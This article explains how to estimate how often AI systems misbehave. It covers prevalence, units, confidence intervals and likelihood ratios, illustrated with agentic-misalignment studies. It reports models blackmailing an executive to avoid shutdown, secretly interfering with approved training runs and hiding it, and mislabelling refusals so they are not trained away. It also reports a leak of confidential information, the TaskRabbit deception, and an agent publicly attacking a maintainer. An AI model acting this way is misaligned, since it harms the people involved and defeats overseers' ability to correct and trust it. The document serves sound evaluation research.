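# From a Found Failure to a Failure Rate: Estimating How Often AI Systems Misbehave

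## What a failure rate measures and what one failure shows

AI developers and some outside researchers test models by giving them tasks and reading what they do. Many of these tests are designed to find unwanted behaviour, such as lying to a user or helping with a crime. A found failure means that a particular system behaved this way at least once in a particular setting. It doesn't show how often the system fails in everyday use, and evaluators usually need a different kind of test to measure that.

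In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Fortune (2025) reported a blackmail rate of 96% for two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. People conclude from such results both that models can blackmail and that they often do. The simulations establish the first claim, but the 96% is a share of test runs in a scenario that researchers wrote, and Anthropic stated alongside the results that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. To conclude that models blackmail often, one would also need to know how frequently deployed models face a situation like the one in the test.

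### Prevalence as a weighted sum

Prevalence is the share of a stated unit of real use (responses, conversations, agent runs) in which a failure occurs over a stated period. Take conversations as the unit and divide them into kinds of situation. Each kind has a frequency *f*, its share of all conversations. Each also has a conditional failure rate *r*, the share of conversations of that kind in which the system fails. Then

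prevalence = *f*₁ × *r*₁ + *f*₂ × *r*₂ + *f*₃ × *r*₃ + …

with one term for every kind of situation. The frequencies add up to 1, and together they make up the deployment distribution, the mix of situations that the system meets in real use. A constructed scenario yields an estimate of a single *r* and leaves the matching *f* blank.

How much a situation adds to the prevalence of failure depends on both how often it arises and how often the system fails in it. Suppose a system fails 96% of the time in a situation that arises once in 10 million conversations. That situation adds 0.96 × 1/10,000,000 to the prevalence, or about 1 in 10 million. If the same system fails only 1% of the time in a situation that arises once in 100 conversations, that adds 0.01 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which is about a thousand times more. Ranking the two problems by their conditional failure rates would put the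 one that adds less to the prevalence first.

Multiplying a failure rate by the volume of use gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product as a first approximation, assuming that conditions stay fixed and that one failure does not make another more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At that volume, the 96% situation produces about ten failures a day and the 1% situation about 10,000. These counts do not measure severity. Ten blackmail attempts a day could well matter more than 10,000 trivial errors, so a decision about release has to weigh both frequency and severity.

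An overall failure rate depends partly on what people use the model for. Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the chance that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs or that the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential. The rate for software development was below 1%, but software made up about 40% of use, so it contributed at most about 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate (0.40 × 1%). A topic with an 8% rate contributes as much with only 5% of traffic. If that topic grew to 10% of traffic, its contribution would double without any change in how the model replies.

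### What a rate belongs to

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model has no single failure rate. The rate an evaluator observes depends on the model, how the behaviour is elicited, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. Estimating a rate in real use requires holding fixed the model, the scaffold, the instructions, the grader, the unit and the period.

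The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps. Some failures cannot occur without a particular part of the scaffold. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a failure they call calculator hacking, in which an OpenAI model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. They counted 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. The rate would be zero for the same model without the browser tool.

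The effects of instructions and time period are hard to separate, because developers revise a model's standing instructions while it is in service. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates drifted while one model was deployed in ChatGPT with how much they changed when a new model replaced it. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the drift within a deployment was larger, although the biggest changes came with new models. They note that revised instructions and other adjustments complicate this comparison. Even so, a rate measured in a model's first two weeks may be a poor guide to its rate in the fourth month.

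The grader is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Graders make mistakes, but even a perfect grader would need a definition of failure, and definitions differ. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses three definitions, each broader than the last. The strict definition counts only harmful replies, the medium one adds every other reply in which the model did not refuse, and the broad one also adds gibberish. For the same transcripts, a broader definition therefore gives an equal or higher failure rate.

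Even with everything else fixed, a single overall rate can hide the fact that one kind of failure became rarer while another became more common. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents in production, used model-based graders to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus strayed from the user's instructions less often but fell into infinite loops more often, so whether it fails less overall depends on how much weight each kind of failure gets.

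### Per response, per conversation, per run, per user

The choice of unit can change a failure rate by a factor of ten or more with no change in the model's behaviour. Suppose each response has a 0.1% chance of containing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in *m* responses is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*m*. That is about 2% for a conversation of 20 responses and 63% for a user who receives 1,000 responses in a month. For an agent run, in which the model works through a whole task in steps, the chance is about 18% if there are 200 steps and each counts as one response.

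Failures are seldom independent, though, so the rate per conversation also depends on how they cluster. If every conversation goes wrong in either all 20 responses or none, the rate per conversation is 0.1%, the same as the rate per response. If no conversation contains more than one failure, it is 2%. In this example, the rate per response therefore determines the rate per conversation only to within a factor of twenty, and narrowing that range requires counting the conversations that contain a failure.

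OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the same signals by message and by user. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of users. These figures measure how often the situations occur, not how often the model fails in them, so they belong in the *f* column of the sum. The gap between units arises in the same way for failure rates.

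Published rates sometimes mix units, such as prompts and responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. The card gives a count of four prompts out of 328 on which the model produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card omits the number of harmful responses, which is the number relevant to users. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

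| Source | What it counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Harassing output from GPT-5.4 | Response | 0.063% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | Conversation | 0.076% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | User active in a week | 0.07% |
| *Wink* | Misbehaviour by a coding agent | Agent run | about 29% |

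Three of these four percentages are nearly equal, but only by coincidence. *Wink* counts ordinary faults such as failed tool calls, over runs that give the agent many chances to commit one, so its 29% doesn't show that coding agents are hundreds of times less safe than chatbots.

### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

Evaluators nearly always estimate a rate from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Larger samples give narrower intervals. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of their conversations that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The four prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 card come to 1.2%, but Kaur calculates an interval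 of 0.33% to 3.09%, whose top is more than nine times its bottom.

A test that produces no failures still gives an interval for the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For all but small samples, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and said it was valid for *n* above 30.

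AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3/520, or about 0.58%. The exact formula gives 0.57%, or 1 in 174. With 100,000 trials and no failures, the limit falls to 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. Both tests produce a perfect score, but if each trial represented one conversation, then at 100 million conversations a day the smaller test would be compatible with as many as 570,000 failures a day and the larger one with 3,000.

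An evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to 1 in 10 million, the frequency of the rare situation in the worked example. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure with that frequency is unlikely to appear in a test of 1 million conversations; the chance of seeing even one case is about 10%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that, at the present scale of use, events that are almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur too often to ignore after release.

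This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and come from the deployment distribution. A hundred runs of a single scenario are not a hundred independent samples of real use, and a larger sample does not correct for a difference between test and deployment inputs. Kaur gives the most extreme case, in which all of a system's failures fall in one region of possible inputs that the test almost never samples but real users reach constantly. The test may find no failures, however large it is, while the system fails most of its users. Without some further reason to think that the test resembles real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it can be very narrow around the wrong quantity.

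### Two purposes of testing

Evaluators test models for two purposes, which Williams and colleagues describe as intertwined. One is to learn how a model behaves under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to arise in ordinary traffic. The other is to learn which kinds of misbehaviour will occur after release, and how often. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes measuring behaviour across a whole population of inputs from automated red teaming, in which software searches for inputs that elicit severe or varied failures.

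A good stress test concentrates on inputs where failure is likely, because if an evaluator sampled ordinary conversations, nearly all the tests would be on harmless ones. The weighted sum then uses how often the evaluator chose each kind of input instead of how often it occurs in real use. OpenAI says it selects the examples in its mental-health tests because they are likely to draw bad responses, and that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

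The distortion is large and varies by type of misbehavior. OpenAI keeps sets of "challenging prompts", real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts, while in production it produced harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses, a rate about 330 times lower. Dividing by 330 would not give the right production rate for other categories. On sexual content, the model failed on only 6.7% of the challenging prompts, less than a third of the harassment figure, but its production rate was higher, at 110.2 per 100,000. On non-violent wrongdoing, it passed every challenging prompt but still failed 11.4 times per 100,000 in production.

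Such a test does not always show whether a model's behavior is getting better or worse. Across three changes of model, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the production rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The score on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction as the production rate in seven of these cases and in the opposite direction in three. In the other three, all on extremism, the score stayed at zero.

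Some of the lost information is recoverable. For each category, the same researchers fitted a curve relating earlier models' scores on the challenging prompts to their production rates, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's scores into estimated production rates. The estimate for violence was 12.1 per 100,000, close to the actual 13.7, but the estimate for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7, compared with an actual rate of 11.4. The method also depends on production data from earlier models, so a developer must measure prevalence directly before it can infer it from a stress test.

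Adaptive red teaming gives even less information about the failure rate. An expert may try a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, and stop when one succeeds. Kaur argues that this counts as one trial, not a hundred, because the attempts are neither independent nor alike. The success is good evidence that the system can fail in that way, but "one in a hundred" would reflect the expert's persistence as much as the system's behavior. A more skilled expert would have produced a different fraction.

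## Failures found in constructed scenarios

Anthropic's blackmail simulations, published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, are the best-known test of AI models in a constructed scenario. Researchers have since rerun the scenario on newer models and described how they write such scenarios, which makes it easier to judge what conclusions the study's percentages can support.

### The blackmail scenario

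The model played "Alex", an AI with control of an email account and access to all the emails of a fictional company. Futurism reported that Alex could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down later that day. The researchers also gave Alex a goal. In excerpts printed in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the goal is to serve American interests, and the company's new leadership has other priorities. The model's task was to read the emails and send suitable replies, and it had no access to other company systems.

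The emails also ruled out the obvious alternatives to blackmail. One excerpt from the model's output lists the obstacles: a colleague had already tried and failed to persuade the executive, the chief executive had endorsed the shutdown, and the security team knew about it. Fortune described the model as having two real options left, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Anthropic's researchers designed the scenario this way deliberately. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that the researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

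Futurism gives the number of runs as 100. The two news reports list these blackmail rates:

| Model | Blackmail rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Fortune, Futurism |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Fortune |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Futurism |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Fortune, Futurism |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Fortune, Futurism |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | Fortune |

The models come from five developers, so the cause was not specific to Anthropic's training. The behaviour also does not look like a random slip. In reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues present as typical, the model identifies the affair as leverage, notes that using it could count as blackmail, and goes ahead because "the stakes are high".

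### Reruns on later models

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the article by Kutasov and colleagues, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in tests of this scenario. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat conversations without tools. This left the model poorly prepared to act alone with an email account. They believe it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In an experiment that fits this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 was given a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and it misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

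Some of the perfect scores are better evidence than others. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas that closely resembled the test, and such training can suppress the tested behaviour without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic withheld the full results for these scenarios from Haiku 4.5's system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests, because the model often wrote that it recognised the scenarios as tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage, in which the company says of its test suite that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations of this kind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test.

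Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 or its successors on these lookalikes, so these models' scores are stronger evidence of a real change. But the scenario has been public since June 2025, and later models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's 0% score describes its performance on the current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

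A test can also find no failures because it is very small. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting technique, reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario from the same original study, and no model took the harmful action. In the espionage scenario, each model refused three times out of three under each prompt. By the formula for tests without failures, three refusals are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

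The newest results come from scenarios written to be more realistic. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the original scenarios "highly synthetic and contrived". They wrote 35 new ones, set in seven industries that use AI heavily, such as finance, healthcare and law. They removed the time pressure and let the agent come across threats and temptations during ordinary office tasks. They ran each of ten models through every scenario 25 times, for 875 runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved most, and the highest and lowest rates differed by 62 percentage points.

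For some recent models, then, harmful behaviour does not depend on the urgency of the original story. But the new rates are not comparable with the 96%, because Zhang and colleagues count a much wider range of acts, including gaming a performance measure and misleading a user.

### What the 96% measures

The 96% is a conditional failure rate. It estimates how often Claude Opus 4 resorts to blackmail given this goal, these emails and this deadline. The estimate is fairly precise, because 96 cases in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%. But all 100 runs use the same story, so they count as only one sample for the broader question of what Opus 4 does whenever a company is about to replace it.

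The matching frequency is hard to guess because the story requires several things to happen together. An agent must have access to private email, learn that it faces shutdown, find compromising material about the person responsible, and have no legitimate way to object. If, for illustration, each of these held independently in 1 agent run in 100, all four would coincide in 1 run in 100 million. The true figure could be far higher, because real conditions are not independent (an agent that can read everyone's email is more likely to find both the shutdown plan and the affair). Still, in tests like this, each detail a writer adds to make blackmail more likely also tends to make the situation rarer, so *r* rises while *f* falls.

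The exact scenario probably matters less than similar situations. Hardly any deployed agent will discover an executive's affair on the afternoon it is due to be shut down, but many may face a conflict that shares one or two of those features. Testing one scenario cannot show how the failure rate changes when the details do. If the rate drops to zero as soon as one detail changes, this failure adds almost nothing to the overall prevalence of failure, but if it stays at even 1% across a large family of workplace conflicts, it could add a great deal.

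The 35 scenarios in *AM-Bench* cover a wider range of situations, but their average failure rate does not measure prevalence either. Zhang and colleagues wrote one scenario for each combination of seven industries and five kinds of threat. A plain average weights all 35 equally, as if an agent in a sales department were as likely to face shutdown as to lose access to some of its data, but nobody has measured how often agents face each of these situations.

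### Searching until something fails

To find failures, Lynch and colleagues think of a setting in which an agent's misbehaviour would do harm and write it up as a simulated deployment. They run it with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model plays the people and surroundings while another acts as the agent. They then read the transcripts, adjust the scenario and try again. When a transcript gives compelling evidence of harmful behaviour, they publish it as a case study.

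Researchers who find a failure in a constructed scenario report how many times they ran the finished scenario, but seldom how many scenarios and drafts they tried before it. Both numbers are needed to interpret the failure. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, whatever the scenario. A researcher who tries 200 scenarios once each has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. If the model misbehaves in only 0.1% of runs, 2,000 attempts give about the same chance. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts cannot tell whether the model misbehaves in 1% of runs or 0.1%.

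Searching can also inflate the measured rate in the scenario that researchers end up choosing. If a model fails 10% of the time in each of 50 scenarios and researchers run each one 20 times, there is an 89% probability that at least one scenario will produce five or more failures, an apparent rate of 25% or higher. Running the chosen scenario again corrects this error, because the new runs will fail about 10% of the time. But it does not correct for the choice of scenario. Researchers looking for failures keep the scenarios where the true rate is high and drop the others, so a rate can be accurate for its scenario and still be far above the rate in similar situations.

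After finding a failure in each of their agent scenarios, Lynch and colleagues collected 20 runs per model. They call the resulting rates a rough ballpark. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a training run that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and ten other models never did in 200 combined runs.

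Those numbers do not rank the models fairly. The researchers had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody looked for a version of the scenario in which it would fail. The researchers call this problem adverse selection. Tailoring probably does not fully explain the differences between models, because Opus 4.5 was a main target and never interfered in secret, though it interfered openly in eight runs.

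Rewriting a scenario can also lower its failure rate. In another of their simulations, an agent at Anthropic comes to believe that the company is publishing a misleading safety result. Early drafts gave a human intermediary a more active part, and Opus 4.5 leaked confidential information more often in those drafts than in the final version. With no leaks in 20 runs, the true rate for the final version is probably below 14%, but that limit doesn't apply to the drafts.

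### Anecdotes and tendencies

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare this field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

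They think research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, relies on anecdotes in much the same way. One of their examples is a widely repeated story from the GPT-4 system card, in which the model posed as a blind person to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model, and OpenAI has not published the prompts. They say the blackmail study shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but gives little information about how prone they are to it or how common it is in the real world, because nobody knows whether the models would have done the same in a less contrived situation.

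The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal applies much more to the TaskRabbit story than to the blackmail study. Anthropic ran its blackmail scenario many times and published rates, as Summerfield and colleagues ask. They compare a single bad output to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out, which could be cheating or a mistake. A player who did this 96 times in 100 would not be making a mistake. The objection to the scenario itself is harder to answer, because repeating it shows that the model's behaviour is stable in that story but doesn't show how the model behaves in others.

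*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes a position between the critics and the defenders. It calls the findings "easy to misread" and stresses that they come from staged conditions unlike ordinary use. It also argues that policymakers should treat them as early warnings, partly because researchers cannot fully explain the behaviour or confidently prevent it. These points are compatible, since the findings can warn of what could happen without showing how often it happens now.

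Summerfield and colleagues also want control conditions, which are comparison runs that change only the feature under study. They suspect that some apparent resistance to shutdown is confusion caused by contradictory instructions, and suggest checking whether a model wavers in the same way when the instructions are about which of two desserts to choose.

Lynch and colleagues have since run a well-controlled experiment on a different failure. They asked AI models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When they told Claude Mythos Preview that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When they told it that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead, the figure fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same both times, so the stated consequence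 must account for most of the difference. This finding about cause holds however often such labelling tasks occur in real use.

### What a found failure can establish

One verified case refutes a claim that something never happens. For example, a single threat disproves a developer's claim that its model would not threaten the people who run it, however odd the circumstances. Some researchers claim only that a failure is possible. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study in which a simulated stock trader lied about using an insider tip. The researchers who ran the study called their example an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behavior is in practice.

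Whether a failure in a constructed scenario refutes a developer's claim depends on how the developer words it. The blackmail runs refute "Claude Opus 4 never attempts blackmail", but they refute "Claude Opus 4 would never blackmail a real person" only if the model acts the same way in a simulation as outside one, which Lynch and colleagues do not assume. How much one case should raise an estimate of the failure rate is a separate, statistical question.

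Defenders of this research also argue that severe failures deserve attention even when they are rare. Summerfield and colleagues reject one form of the argument, in which researchers accept weaker evidence for scheming because its consequences could be catastrophic. They are right that a harm's severity does not make it more probable, but it does lower the probability at which a precaution becomes worth taking. A company can think it very unlikely that its email agent will blackmail anyone and still require a person to approve sensitive messages. CSIS recommends such measures, including limits on an agent's tools and human approval for consequential actions. Safeguards that add little work or expense make sense across a wide range of possible failure rates, but a decision to withdraw a useful product depends much more on knowing the rate.

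A scenario may also describe a situation that is rare today but will become common as companies give agents more access. Lynch and colleagues point to a real incident that somewhat resembles the blackmail story. A volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The incident makes it more plausible that deployed agents will act against people who obstruct them.

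The 96% blackmail rate is not a forecast, because models change and so do the situations they are used in. Anthropic reports that Claude's rate in the original scenario fell from 96% to zero within a few releases. The study was useful in practice because it helped Anthropic find that its safety training contained almost no examples of tool use, a weakness that Kutasov and colleagues think affects much more than blackmail. A developer can act on such a finding without knowing how often the original situation occurs.

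The later scores of zero do not show that newer models behave well in general, just as the 96% does not show that AI models often blackmail people. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a perfect score on Anthropic's test and came out near zero in *AM-Bench*. But in the 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, it interfered with the approved training run without permission in 11 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. When it acted as a judge and was told that the correct label would train refusals away, it gave the wrong label in 82.2% of calls.

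## Statistical theory of rare failures

Any test result, whether one failure or a long run of passes, makes some failure rates more plausible and others less so. Kaur calculates the size of this effect and shows that it depends heavily on how rare the failure is. For failures that ordinary tests almost never produce, other researchers extrapolate from near misses, or deliberately make a model fail more often and then correct the estimate to account for this. These methods can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but usually for an event much narrower than misbehaviour in everyday use.

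### The evidence in a clean test

Suppose a model has one of two failure rates, a worrying rate *p*ᵤ or a lower, acceptable rate *p*ₛ. A model with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Dividing this probability at the worrying rate by the same probability at the acceptable rate gives the likelihood ratio of a clean test:

Λ₀ = ((1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ))^*n*

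An evaluator multiplies the earlier odds in favour of the worrying rate by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 nearly rules out the worrying rate.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, to compare a worrying failure rate of 0.001 with an acceptable rate of 0.0005. A model with the worrying rate would get a perfect score 59% of the time, compared with 77% for a model with the acceptable rate. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the worrying rate a probability of 44% after seeing it.

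The same formula gives the sample size an evaluator needs. If the acceptable rate is a fraction *c* of the worrying one, a clean test brings the likelihood ratio down to a target τ when

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)) ≈ −ln τ / (*p*ᵤ(1 − *c*))

The required number of trials therefore grows about tenfold whenever the failure becomes ten times rarer. For an acceptable rate of half the worrying one, the formula gives these approximate numbers:

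| Worrying rate | Trials to halve the odds | Trials to cut the odds tenfold | Trials to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 457 | 914 |
| 0.1% | 1,385 | 4,602 | 9,203 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,048 | 92,096 |

Which column applies depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should approve the model only once the odds of the worrying rate have fallen to 1 in 100. AdvBench is large enough to cut the odds tenfold when the worrying rate is 1%, but too small to halve them when it is 0.1%.

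Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which any one result could shift the odds, given a fixed testing budget. When the question is whether a model is safe, the result that would shift the odds most is a perfect score. With a budget of 100,000 trials, even a perfect score cannot halve the odds that the model fails at a worrying rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Defining failure more broadly would make testing easier, but the test would then measure the rate of the broader category.

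Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

The probability of exactly one failure in *n* independent trials is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Dividing this at the worrying rate by the same expression at the acceptable rate cancels the first *n* and leaves

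Λ₁ = (*p*ᵤ / *p*ₛ) × ((1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ))^(*n* − 1)

In the AdvBench example, this is 2 × 0.77 = 1.54, which would raise a probability of 50% to 61%. The failure is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than the clean result, but neither is nearly enough to establish which rate the model has.

The order reverses when failures are more common. On a logarithmic scale, a clean result shifts the odds towards safety by about *n* × *p*ᵤ × (1 − *c*). A single failure shifts them towards danger by ln(1/*c*) minus that same amount, because the other trials all passed. The two shifts are equal in size when the worrying rate is

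*p*ᵤ ≈ ln(1/*c*) / (2*n*(1 − *c*))

Kaur calls this the crossing rate. For 520 prompts and a halving of the failure rate, it is 0.00133, or about 1 in 750. For 100,000 prompts it is about 7 in a million. Above the crossing rate, a clean result is the stronger evidence.

An evaluator who runs 520 prompts should expect about five failures if the model has a worrying rate of 1%, for example, and two or three if it has the acceptable rate of 0.5%. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07. A single failure has a ratio of 0.15, so it also favours the acceptable rate, because one failure is fewer than either rate predicts. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean result has a ratio of 0.997 and provides almost no evidence, while one failure doubles the odds that the model has the worrying rate.

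The factor is only two because one failure, however rare, cannot multiply the odds by more than the ratio between the two hypothesized rates. If the acceptable rate were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 200,000, the same failure would multiply the odds by almost 100. A developer who says that one failure changes little should therefore state which two rates they are comparing.

### Trials that are not independent

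These formulas treat every prompt as an independent draw, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates and paraphrases. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse another. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

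With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean result would then rise from 0.77 to about 0.93, which is close to no evidence. Kaur describes using this reduced sample size as a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between groups. Under either method, any positive correlation makes a perfect score more likely at a given failure rate, and so less informative.

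A perfect score also gives no information about ρ, because results that never vary cannot show which of them vary together. An evaluator has to take the correlation from an earlier model or a related test that did produce failures, and hope that it carries over. The problem is worse if a model can recognise a test and behaves well throughout it. All its passes then share one cause, so more prompts add hardly any information.

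Skilled red teaming can provide much stronger evidence per trial if each complete campaign counts as one trial. The evaluator replaces the two failure rates in the formula with the campaign's chances of success against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds of an unsafe model by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much for a failure rate of 0.1%.

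If the campaign would also break a safe model 85% of the time, its failure lowers the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to judge a red team. Evaluators can estimate this rate only by running the campaign against a model they know to be unsafe. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate.

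### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how likely a model was to fail. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce 999 refusals and one harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of the unwanted reply the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test set and use the highest values to forecast how the model will behave on many more prompts.

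In a set of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability roughly estimates the level that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest roughly estimates the level that one in 100 reaches. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the tails of many distributions take one of three shapes. The researchers argue that the tail of these scores should take the Gumbel shape, which produces a straight line.

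Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the fit assumes it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, for the top prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1.69, or 2%, for the top prompt in 100,000.

We can also use the fitted tail to forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above some danger level, and the chance that at least one reply fails when each prompt gets one reply. If the elicitation probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

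For their main experiments, they had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude models of the time with sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

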